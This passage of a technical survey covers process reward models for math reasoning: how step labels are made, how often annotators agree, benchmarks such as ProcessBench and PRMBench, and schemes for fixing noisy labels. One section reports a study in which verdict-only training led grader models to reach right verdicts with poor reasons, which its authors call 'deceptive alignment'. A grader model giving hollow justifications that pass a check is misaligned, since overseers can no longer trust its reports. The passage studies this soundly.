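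A developer could instead send annotators right-answer solutions that the PRM scores low. This would find more lucky solutions, but the developer would learn less from each label on average. When a high-scoring solution reaches a wrong answer, the developer already knows that the PRM has made a mistake. A low-scoring solution that reaches the right answer may still contain an error, so many of the labels would only confirm the PRM's score.

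### The results in 2023

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 500 MATH problems that they had kept out of training, with up to 1,860 solutions to each. The conference version of Lightman and colleagues' paper gives the share of problems solved with each way of choosing a solution:

- 78.2% with the PRM;
- 72.4% with an ORM;
- 69.6% with majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

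The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the pool grew, as Cobbe and colleagues' ORM had, while the PRM held steady on the same solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

These figures are now of historical interest because current models solve nearly all MATH problems without such help. They also don't show how much of the PRM's lead came from step labels, because the ORM was trained on a different set of solutions, chosen at random and about ten times as large.

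Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, again using the large PRM to label solutions. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained three kinds of small reward model on them, varying only the labels. The table shows the labels for two solutions that go wrong at step four, assuming the large PRM catches the error.

| Source of labels | Flawed step four, right answer | Flawed step four, wrong answer |
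|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Whole solution correct | Whole solution incorrect |
| Large PRM, one verdict per solution | Whole solution incorrect | Whole solution incorrect |
| Large PRM, step by step | Steps 1–3 correct, step 4 incorrect | Steps 1–3 correct, step 4 incorrect |

The final-answer check and the large PRM's single verdict each give one label per solution. In the table, they differ only when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, so comparing them estimates the harm of treating such solutions as correct. The large PRM also produces the step-by-step labels, so comparing those with its single verdict estimates the value of knowing where the error is.

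Both differences mattered. When each reward model chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step-by-step labels solved the most problems at every training set size. The one trained on the large PRM's single verdicts did noticeably better than the one trained on the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this second gap to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, which the answer check labels as correct. They measured success by final answer, so mislabelling these solutions made the reward model worse even at finding right answers.

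The isolation isn't complete. The large PRM also misses errors, so it must have passed some wrong-answer solutions that the answer check would have rejected. That should have made its verdicts less useful, but they still produced better results than the answer check. However, a small model may simply learn to imitate a larger model's verdicts more easily than the results of an answer check. Lightman and colleagues also suspect that lucky answers are a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere. They consider the large PRM's single verdict the fairer baseline for outcome supervision, but leave the choice to readers.

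### How often experts agree

The reliability of a human label depends on how well annotators agree. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues required three matching verdicts on each solution. The table shows how often the first three experts already agreed.

| Problem set | Solutions judged flawed | Solutions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
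| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement on flawed solutions is lower partly because the experts must name the same step, and flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps, while there is only one way to report no error. But agreement also falls with difficulty in both columns.

The table overstates how often the annotators agreed, because it covers only the solutions that the benchmark kept. Across all four sets, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of these. The rate was probably about 46% with the discarded 30% included. Zheng and colleagues warn that the discarded solutions may involve especially hard problems, which would make the benchmark easier than the material it came from.

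In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logic and science problems, three annotators marked the first error in each solution. The discard rate was lower, at about 15% overall, but annotators who disagreed could read each other's labels and reasons before deciding again, so some of the final agreement came from persuasion.

Results are similar in medical reasoning. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians gave the same verdict on 84.7% of 5,763 steps. Both were reviewing the same labels, already drafted by a program, which may have raised their agreement.

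### Right answers are the hardest to judge

Uesato and colleagues found that annotators agreed on the first error 92% of the time on their training problems. On solutions with right answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the solution contained any error. The 87% figure is less informative than the 92% figure because most right answers to GSM8K problems have sound steps, so two annotators who rarely report errors will agree most of the time by chance.

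Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.915 on the training problems but 0.34 on solutions with right answers, where the annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. For one of the models, at least one annotator found an error in 18.0% of right-answer solutions, and both did in 4.8%, or about a quarter of those.

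The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the two tasks differed and the researchers calculated the 0.915 after using the same problems to remove unreliable annotators. Still, their explanation is plausible: an error that leaves the final answer correct is often subtler than the mistake behind a wrong answer, which is usually fairly clear.

Their examples show how small such errors can be. In one problem, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels. The model divides correctly but writes that the boat takes in 0.2 litres "for every 10 feet" instead of every foot. It later writes that 80 × 0.2 is 1.6, and then gives the right answer, 16. The annotator marked the slip about feet as the first error. Another annotator rejected a different solution because of a blank step before the answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

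In physics, Yeadon and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, about twice as often as they agreed on the exact step. The annotators disagreed most often about how to treat passages where a model tries out an idea and then drops it.

### The pull of the reference answer

The ProcessBench experts had access to reference solutions. An annotator who sees that the final answer is right may read the steps less suspiciously and miss the errors that an answer check can't catch.

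Yeadon and colleagues' model graders showed a similar weakness. Giving them a trusted answer raised the share of flawed traces they caught by 30 percentage points when the trace had a wrong answer, but brought no measurable improvement when it had a right answer. When the team instead labelled each wrong-answer trace's own answer as correct, the graders flagged these traces 39 points less often than they had with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a grader had earlier identified the exact faulty step, but it now passed the trace in 98 of them.

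Having graders judge a trace before seeing its final answer didn't fully solve the problem, because they withdrew some correct objections once they learned the answer was right.

None of these graders was human, but Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that they could also see the reference answer when they settled their own labels, and that this may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in traces with correct answers. If the ProcessBench experts had the same tendency, the true trace error rates would be higher than the published ones.

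### Can people still label the newest models?

People can still grade the steps of written-up solutions, but it takes a lot of time. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the annotators had graduate training in mathematics, and all of them had the official solutions. Grading the 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset with as many labels as PRM800K would take around 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

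Pandit and colleagues asked the models for tidy, exam-style proofs, which are far shorter than raw reasoning traces. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes 1,803 right-answer traces from the reasoning model MiniMax-M2, which average about 410 steps. At 30 seconds per step, a person would need nearly three and a half hours to read an average trace. The annotators on that project corrected labels drafted by a program, and the labels were for types of thinking, which doesn't require checking whether each step is correct.

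Language models have also helped annotate traces from 2026 models. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists had time to label only 174 of the 237 traces. Two language models labelled all 237 by debating them, and the lead author settled the differences. The human and machine labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance.

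In research mathematics, just reading a proof can take a lot of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), five mathematicians first had to turn the model's output into a form that people could evaluate. Style may be part of the difficulty, since *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports complaints from mathematicians that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. In its comparison of proofs of results from Euclid's *Elements*, AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs, judged by which earlier results they cited.

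Formal proof avoids part of this work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Fatigue and the conclusion don't affect this kind of step grader, but it checks only the formal version. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the published claim and that the explanation in ordinary language is correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the ten main results, but cautions against assuming that people have independently reconstructed every informal proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* points out that very few people can do this checking.

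## What does a grader learn from each kind of label?

A PRM learns to predict the labels in its training data. A grader trained on rollout labels should therefore predict whether the right answer will follow, while one trained on human labels should predict whether a person would accept the step. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this by training similar PRMs on rollout labels, human labels and another language model's judgments.

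### One model, three kinds of label

All the PRMs started from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. For the rollout labels, Qwen models wrote 860,000 solutions and then eight continuations from each step, and the team used hard labels. For the judge labels, a larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the same 860,000 solutions. The team told it to check each step in turn and stop at the first error, but didn't give it the right answer. The human labels came from 264,000 samples in PRM800K. The team also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's published rollout labels.

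| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 scores are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, and the best-of-8 figures are averages over seven other tests. The last three rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. None of the PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

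The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts was the best of the four at finding errors in GSM8K solutions, with an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, its F1 fell to 19.8, while the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.3, even though those labels covered only MATH problems.

The two rollout-trained PRMs failed on Omni-MATH in different ways. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 95% of the correct solutions but located only 4% of the errors. The other located 12% of the errors but also reported an error in almost half of the correct solutions. A grader that has learned step value could well report such false errors on very hard problems, where even sound steps have a low value.

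### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

Only the comparison between rollout and judge labels is controlled, because those two PRMs were trained on the same solutions. Judge labels gave an F1 6.4 points higher than rollout labels did.

The solutions in PRM800K are different, and most are convincing but wrong, so the human-trained PRM's lead may reflect the choice of solutions as well as the labels. ProcessBench may also favour that PRM, because human annotators labelled both datasets by looking for the first error.

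The sample counts are hard to compare. PRM800K has only about 75,000 solutions, so the 264,000 samples can't all be different whole solutions. Perhaps each alternative step that annotators rated counts as a separate sample. Still, a shortage of rollout labels doesn't seem to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained a PRM on six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, and its F1 was 40.2, almost the same as with 860,000 solutions.

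The model that learns from the labels matters a great deal as well. The comparison in *GPRM*, where Zhang and colleagues are a different team, includes a PRM that also learned from PRM800K but started from Llemma-7B, an older mathematics model. Its F1 was 38.4, which is 18 points below the Qwen model trained on human labels and slightly below the one trained on the Qwen team's rollouts. (The training methods may also have differed.)

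*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, where a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels had a very low F1. However, rollouts may not be the best automatic way to label steps. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), labels based on a different measure of how far a step moves a model towards the right answer beat rollout labels on all four parts of ProcessBench.

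### Why best-of-N reverses the ranking

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Three use a guessed formula without proof and reach the right answer, and the other five contain mistakes that lead to wrong answers. A PRM that predicts success will tend to pick one of the three guesses, which counts as a success under best-of-8 because the answer is right. A PRM that checks soundness should give all eight a low score, so the one it ranks first may well have a wrong answer, and the PRM then loses credit under best-of-8 even though it was right to mark down the unproven formula.

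If one of the eight solutions were sound, a perfect step grader would pick it and get the right answer. So this explanation applies mainly to problems where the model writes no sound solution. Such problems probably exist in the Qwen team's tests. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions that reached the right answer, written by the same model that wrote the best-of-8 candidates. Flawed steps were more common on harder problems, as in ProcessBench.

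The reversal is weak evidence, though. The rollout-trained PRM leads the human-trained one by only one percentage point, and about two thirds of that lead comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate-level science and mathematics questions, on which it picked a right answer 13 more times. On OlympiadBench, where right answers with flawed steps should be common, the human-trained PRM was slightly ahead (44.0% against 43.6%). Best-of-8 may not be sensitive enough to distinguish these graders, whereas their F1 scores differ by more than 16 points.

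### Errors behind right answers

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a flawed step and a right answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error in these solutions. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located it 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on PRM800K. These averages give the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Weighting every solution equally gives 3.6% and 33.4%.

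Subtracting these cases from the PRMs' overall results shows how often they located errors that led to a wrong answer:

| ProcessBench part | Math-Shepherd labels: wrong answer | Math-Shepherd labels: right answer | PRM800K labels: wrong answer | PRM800K labels: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 20.6% | 9.6% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.4% | 4.3% | 37.0% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 5.4% | 1.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

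The human-trained PRM located errors almost as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located errors about half as often, or less, when the answer was right. Its training should produce this drop, because an error that leaves the answer unchanged needn't lower the solver's chance of success. If errors were harder to spot when the answer was right, the human-trained PRM should have had a similar drop.

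PRM800K contains few solutions that have flawed steps but reach the right answer, so the human-trained PRM must have learned to find such errors mostly from solutions with wrong answers. It still missed about two thirds of the errors in right-answer solutions.

Part of the contrast comes from how often each PRM reports errors. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels rarely reports any. Math-Shepherd's own PRM, which started from a different model, reports them more often. It located 13.9% of the errors in solutions with correct final answers, but it also rejected correct solutions more often. Only two of the eleven PRMs in the comparison located more than half of these errors, and both were trained on labels where rollouts and a judge agreed.

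### When a step grader becomes an answer grader

If a developer scores a solution by multiplying its step scores or taking the lowest one, the lowest score has the most influence on which solution wins. Zhang and colleagues found that for four open PRMs (Math-Shepherd's, Skywork's 7B model and two versions of EurusPRM), the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If every step of an eight-step solution were equally likely to have the lowest score, the final step would have it 12.5% of the time.

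The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs seem to choose between solutions largely by whether the answer looks right, as an ORM would. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers' habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N. The labels probably contribute too, because a rollout label on the last step is almost the same as the result of checking the answer, and EurusPRM derives its step scores from a model that learned only from labels on whole solutions.

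The position of the lowest score is only a warning sign. A PRM that estimates whether all the steps so far are correct may also give its lowest score at the end, because each added step is another chance for an error.

Jia and colleagues saw a clearer case when they trained a PRM on final-answer labels alone. For each partial trace, the PRM estimated the probability that the steps so far contained an error, and the highest estimate was its prediction for the whole solution. The PRM soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else, even though this training should have taught it to find errors, since a solution is flawed if any part of it is. The last partial trace is the whole solution, so the PRM could predict the label there without judging any earlier point.

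Their remedy replaces the highest estimate with a weighted average:

prediction = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + … + e^(p_T/α))

Here p_t is the estimated probability of an error in the first t steps. Higher estimates get more weight, but every point in the solution gets some, so the early steps still affect training. α controls how evenly the weight is spread. The result approaches the maximum when α is very small and a plain average when it is very large.

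Jia and colleagues report that this method beat other PRMs trained on final answers, both at finding errors and in best-of-N selection. But the weighting can't correct the labels, which still mark a flawed solution as error-free if its final answer is right.

### How to combine step scores

The right way to combine step scores into one score for a solution depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. Using only the last score could miss an early error, as in the milk problem, where the last step correctly multiplies a wrong number.

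A rollout-trained PRM's last score already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying it by the earlier ones counts the same doubts several times. Consider two invented solutions to one problem:

- Solution A scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. It starts with a difficult approach and makes it work.
- Solution B scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. It starts well and ends with a doubtful answer.

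The product is 0.23 for A and 0.29 for B, so multiplying the scores selects B. Using only the last score selects A, which is far more likely to have the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the last score for rollout-trained PRMs, and the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their best-of-8 results support this only in part:

| PRM | Last score | Product | Minimum |
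|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, Math-Shepherd labels | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen model, PRM800K labels | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |

The first and third rows fit the recommendation, but the second doesn't. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the PRM in the first row no longer did better with the last score (69.3%) than with the product (69.5%). The choice of rule can also change which labels look better. With the best rule for each set of labels, the Qwen model scored 65.4% with Math-Shepherd's labels and 65.6% with human ones, a gap of 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

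Multiplying step scores also penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, while five steps at 0.92 give 0.66, so the shorter solution scores higher even though each of its steps scores lower. The geometric mean, the T-th root of the product for a solution of T steps, removes this penalty.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied the two rules, the product and the geometric mean, to the same step scores. With a Qwen PRM and 32 solutions per problem, the rules picked different solutions to 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems. Each rule got 447 GSM8K answers right, and on MATH the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. In most of the disagreements, both chosen solutions had the right answer. A developer who looks only at accuracy would hardly notice a change of rule, even if it affected which reasoning users saw.

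Zheng also deleted a step from one solution in each pool and scored the edited version. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which tends to raise the product. Across seven graders and two problem sets, the deletion changed which solution was chosen more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points but was small for the Qwen PRM.

### An ORM that agreed with the step labels

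A grader trained on final-answer labels can agree more with step labels than with the labels it learned from. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM on final-answer labels and compared its predictions with both kinds of label for the same GSM8K solutions. The predictions matched human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched final-answer labels on only 77%.

Some of this gap could come from the early steps. In the milk solution that fails at step four, a person labels the first three steps correct, but final-answer labeling counts every step as incorrect. An ORM trained on many solutions that start this way and succeed will predict success after each of the first three steps, which matches the person's labels. However, Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the final step alone, where this explanation doesn't apply.

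They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer, so it learns to predict the label by checking the steps. As evidence, they compare solutions with right final answers. Of these, 11.4% had a flawed step when majority voting chose the answer, but only 4.4% did when the ORM chose it. An ORM that checked only answers should not have changed this rate.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. It depends on how hard the answer is to compute without the written reasoning, and on how often flawed steps lead to right answers. They do so fairly rarely in GSM8K, but often enough in harder sets such as Omni-MATH that final-answer labels would train an ORM to accept many flawed solutions.

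The effect may partly hold on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter ORM on ProcessBench by giving it each partial solution separately. Its average F1 was 38.9, higher than that of Math-Shepherd's PRM (31.5) but far below that of the PRM trained on human labels (56.5), which is a tenth of the ORM's size.

### PRMBench

ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first error, but not which kinds of error it misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to test this, with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert particular types of error, such as contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular reasoning. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and judged over 92% of the changes correct. The final score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random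 guessing scores 50.

People scored 83.8, while the best models in the original study scored 68.8. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0, below random guessing. One problem was a tendency to accept almost any step. A PRM from the RLHFlow project, also trained on rollout labels, accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 13% of incorrect ones.

One example asks for the product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8). The first seven steps of the solution make good progress, but the next six use a formula for adding sines when the sines need to be multiplied. The solution then drops that formula and still reaches the right answer, 1/8. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored the six misguided steps between 72 and 79 out of 100, about the same as several of the good steps before them. Its score fell sharply, to 36, only at the step that states the right answer.

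The same example shows that PRMBench tests more than soundness. Its labels mark all six steps as wrong, but one step just states the formula for adding sines, which is true. The benchmark also counts redundant steps as errors, so a grader can lose points for accepting a sound step that doesn't help.

Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 results for seven PRMs. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.05. For example, Math-Shepherd's PRM beat a Qwen PRM at best-of-8, 74.3% to 73.4%, despite scoring 18.5 points lower on PRMBench. But the seven best-of-8 results ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so small random differences could easily have changed their order.

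PRMBench scores have since risen. In November 2026, *GPRM*'s best model reached 74.6, the highest score in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues but still below the human score. The general models in that comparison are from 2024, so newer ones may do better. GPRM was trained first on a stronger model's explanations of deliberately inserted errors, then on hard examples from PRM800K. Unlike most PRMs, it is given the later steps before it judges the current one. With those steps, it put the first error at the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, compared with 37.6% without them. But the later steps include the final answer, which could make the grader more lenient towards flawed steps that lead to a correct answer.

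PRMs trained on PRM800K may have an advantage on this benchmark because their training data may include the original solutions. That could explain part of the gap between the Qwen model trained on PRM800K, which scores 58.3, and Math-Shepherd's PRM. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that further training on 12,000 paired examples raised an existing Qwen PRM from 65.5 to 67.2.

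### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader that explains its verdicts can itself reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models that judge which of two responses is better. It split human experts' explanations into separate reasons and measured how many of these each model also gave.

In one example, a user asked for adverts of no more than 100 characters for an app called Tips. Experts preferred the second of two responses for four reasons, including that the first left out the app's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3's explanation included three of the experts' reasons, while o3-mini's included none and instead cited the response's emoji and its description of its adverts as under 100 characters. Over the whole test, the two models chose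 the better response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons.

Training a grader on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues started with a model that matched 25% of the experts' reasons. Training that rewarded only the right choice lowered this to 21%, while training with a reward that also depended on the reasons raised it to 37%. The two versions chose the right response about equally often during training, so the difference in their reasons didn't show up in their verdicts. With verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

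Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect different goals. Their results show that the models gave poor reasons, but don't show that the models were protecting other goals. Even the best models had only about a 40% match with the experts, though a low match doesn't always mean that a reason is bad, since a model may notice a real flaw that the experts didn't mention.

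The study covers preferences between responses, including creative writing, so it doesn't show how often mathematical step graders have the same problem. ProcessBench wouldn't detect the problem, because it gives full credit for naming the right step, whatever reason the grader gives.

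## How do hybrid schemes settle disagreements?

Rollouts miss errors that a solver can recover from, and a judge that reads the steps misses errors that look plausible, so some developers have tried combining the two kinds of evidence. Others have tried to get more information from the answer check than a single verdict per solution. When the evidence conflicts, some schemes discard the solution, some change its labels, and others train a PRM to identify which step is at fault.

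### Keeping only the agreements

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team combined the rollout and judge labels for their 860,000 solutions using consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both sets of labels mark the first error at the same step or neither marks an error. About 40% of the solutions remained. A PRM trained on this filtered set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The three PRMs hardly differed in best-of-8 selection.

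Keeping only the solutions on which rollouts and the judge agree makes labels more reliable if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. Suppose rollouts are right about 50% of solutions and the judge about 60%, independently. Both are right about 30% of solutions and both are wrong about 20%. If their verdicts match in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, 4% of solutions pass the filter with a wrong label. The filter then keeps 34% of solutions, and 88% of those have the right label.

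Hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues think noise had hidden the difference.

The team then filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million, the size that Xie and colleagues list for the Qwen team's released 7B PRM. That PRM has an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a 72B version has 78.3. The filter can't explain all of this performance, because in the earlier trial it only matched the judge labels, which had given an F1 of 46.5, and the later training set was more than four times as large. But the 7B PRM didn't just copy its judge, because the judge model scores only 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself.

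The gains were smaller on final answers. The 7B and 72B PRMs averaged 67.6% and 69.3% in best-of-8 selection, compared with 66.2% for majority voting and 68.9% for a 72B ORM.

### What the filter removes

The table applies the filter to solutions from earlier sections, with plausible verdicts from each method.

| Solution | First error according to rollouts | First error according to the judge | Result |
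|---|---|---|---|
| Milk problem: step four adds the leftover milk, and one rollout repairs this | Step five | Step four | Dropped |
| Milk problem: errors in steps three and four cancel | Step three, if every rollout from it fails | Step three | Kept with the right label |
| "x = 3 because 3 is prime", and the judge objects | None | Step one | Dropped |
| "x = 3 because 3 is prime", and the judge misses the flaw | None | None | Kept with the wrong label |
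| Sound solution to a problem that the completer rarely solves | A sound step | None | Dropped |

The two rows about the prime number show a weakness in the rule. When rollouts can't detect a flaw, the rule keeps the solution only if the judge misses the flaw too, so every such solution it keeps trains the PRM to accept bad reasoning. The PRM can learn to reject these flaws only from other examples, such as similar reasoning in solutions that fail. This is an inference from the rule, since Zhang and colleagues report how many solutions they dropped but not what kinds.

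The PRMs do seem to learn from those other examples. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, the 7B version located 53.9% of the errors behind right answers and the 72B version 58.1%. The same base model trained on human labels had managed 38.2%. Weighting every solution equally gives 55.7% and 65.6% for the two PRMs. Subtracting these cases from the overall results, as before, gives the rates for errors that led to wrong answers:

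| ProcessBench part | 7B: wrong answer | 7B: right answer | 72B: wrong answer | 72B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0% | 68.1% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.0% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 62.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 64.5% |

OlympiadBench was the only subset where the PRMs did noticeably worse when the final answer was right. But ProcessBench doesn't record error types, so these averages could hide a weakness on unsupported guesses, which are harder to learn to detect from failed solutions.

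A developer can also filter a model's step checks against human labels. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, describes two projects, ThinkPRM and R-PRM, in which a strong model wrote out its checks of each step. Both projects kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck can stay in the data with its faulty step correctly marked wrong, because a human annotator has read that step. But the method needs human step labels, which few subjects have.

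SPARE uses a model to match each step with the relevant parts of a reference solution and judge it in a single pass, without rollouts or human step labels. Rizvi and colleagues checked some labels by hand and found that, of SPARE and rollout-based search, one had better precision (how many reported errors are real) and the other better recall (how many real errors are reported). They suggest combining the two. When they build pairs of better and worse solutions for training, the better one must have the right answer and a higher average step score, so they discard pairs in which the final answer and the step scores favour different solutions.

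### Discounting repaired errors

Discarding solutions wastes data and may remove mostly hard cases. Xie and colleagues keep every solution and correct its labels in two stages.

The first stage deals with rollouts that reach the right answer only by undoing the step being tested, step t. A 7-billion-parameter language model reads each successful rollout. If a later step explicitly corrects or rejects step t, the rollout counts as a failure for step t.

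In the milk problem, the only successful rollout from step four undid that step's mistake. Xie and colleagues' rule no longer counts that rollout as a success, which leaves zero successes out of eight. The first error is then correctly placed at step four instead of step five.

On steps from PRM800K, the correction raised agreement with human labels from 61–67%, depending on the completer, to 67–69%. A judge with 14 billion parameters raised it to as much as 71%, which still left about three in ten labels different from the human ones.

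The second stage lets the PRM revise the labels it was trained on. It scores every step, and each label is then updated as follows:

new label = the PRM's score, if |score − old label| > δ; otherwise the old label

Suppose a sound step has the label 0 because all eight rollouts failed, and the PRM scores it 0.80. In the first round δ is 0.3, so the label becomes 0.80. The PRM trains again on the new labels and might now score the step 0.95. In the second round δ is 0.2, so the label stays at 0.80. In the third round δ is 0.1, and the label rises to 0.95 if the score hasn't changed.

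This rule doesn't distinguish bad labels from bad predictions. Xie and colleagues argue that a large gap is more likely due to a bad label, because the first stage has already removed much of the noise. But about 30% of labels on PRM800K are still in dispute, so this assumption isn't obviously safe. If a PRM has learned a common mistake from its labels, its predictions could then confirm that mistake.

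In their tests, however, both stages helped. Training on 128,000 solutions with ordinary hard labels gave an F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench. The first stage raised it to 44.3 and the second to 57.4. The final PRM still flagged errors in many correct solutions to hard problems. It accepted only 62% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, whereas the Qwen team's 7B PRM accepted 83%.

In one example, a solution that needs the prime factors of 10,101 wrongly treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37). The PRM trained on ordinary labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, the PRM from the first stage gave it 42.6, and the final PRM 35.8. The solution's final answer is wrong, so an answer check would have rejected it anyway.

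Flawed steps that lead to right answers are harder for both stages to detect. A rollout that starts from "x = 3 because 3 is prime" can reach the right answer without correcting the reasoning, so the first stage leaves the label at "correct". The second stage can lower the label, but only if the PRM has already learned to give such steps low scores.

### Dividing by the difficulty of the problem

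Ding and colleagues correct rollout labels without a judge. A low success rate after a step may mean that the step is bad or that the problem is hard for the completer. To separate the two, they compare it with the completer's success rate on the whole problem:

label = min(success rate after the step / success rate on the problem, 1)

They use this formula only near the apparent error, meaning the first step with no successful rollout and the two steps before it. Any earlier step counts as correct. Suppose the completer solves a problem in half of its attempts, and its rollouts first fail completely at step six:

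| Step | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label | Ding and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step four leaves the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer where it started, so the step gets full credit, although its soft label would have been only 0.50. Step five cuts that chance sharply, so it gets a low label. Unlike the hard label, this low label allows for the possibility that step five is the real error and that one rollout happened to repair it.

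The division also makes labels from different completers easier to combine. A strong completer might solve a problem 80% of the time but succeed only 20% of the time after a certain step. A weaker one might go from 40% to 10%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the step a label of 0.25 in both cases.

Ding and colleagues trained their PRM on 197,000 examples from three small completers, and it reached an F1 of 59.1. They present this as an improvement from 19.9, but 19.9 is the base model's score when prompted to act as a judge. The difference therefore includes everything gained from PRM training and doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the labels. PRMs trained from the same base model on uncorrected rollout labels had scored 28.9 and 40.1, though on different solutions.

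Jia and colleagues found much less benefit in a closer comparison. When they applied the correction to Math-Shepherd's solutions, they got an F1 of 29.1, against 27.8 for the uncorrected labels. Their completer was an older model, which may have limited the gain. Some of Ding and colleagues' success may also come from their choice of data, since they sampled rollouts only for problems that the completer could solve reasonably often.

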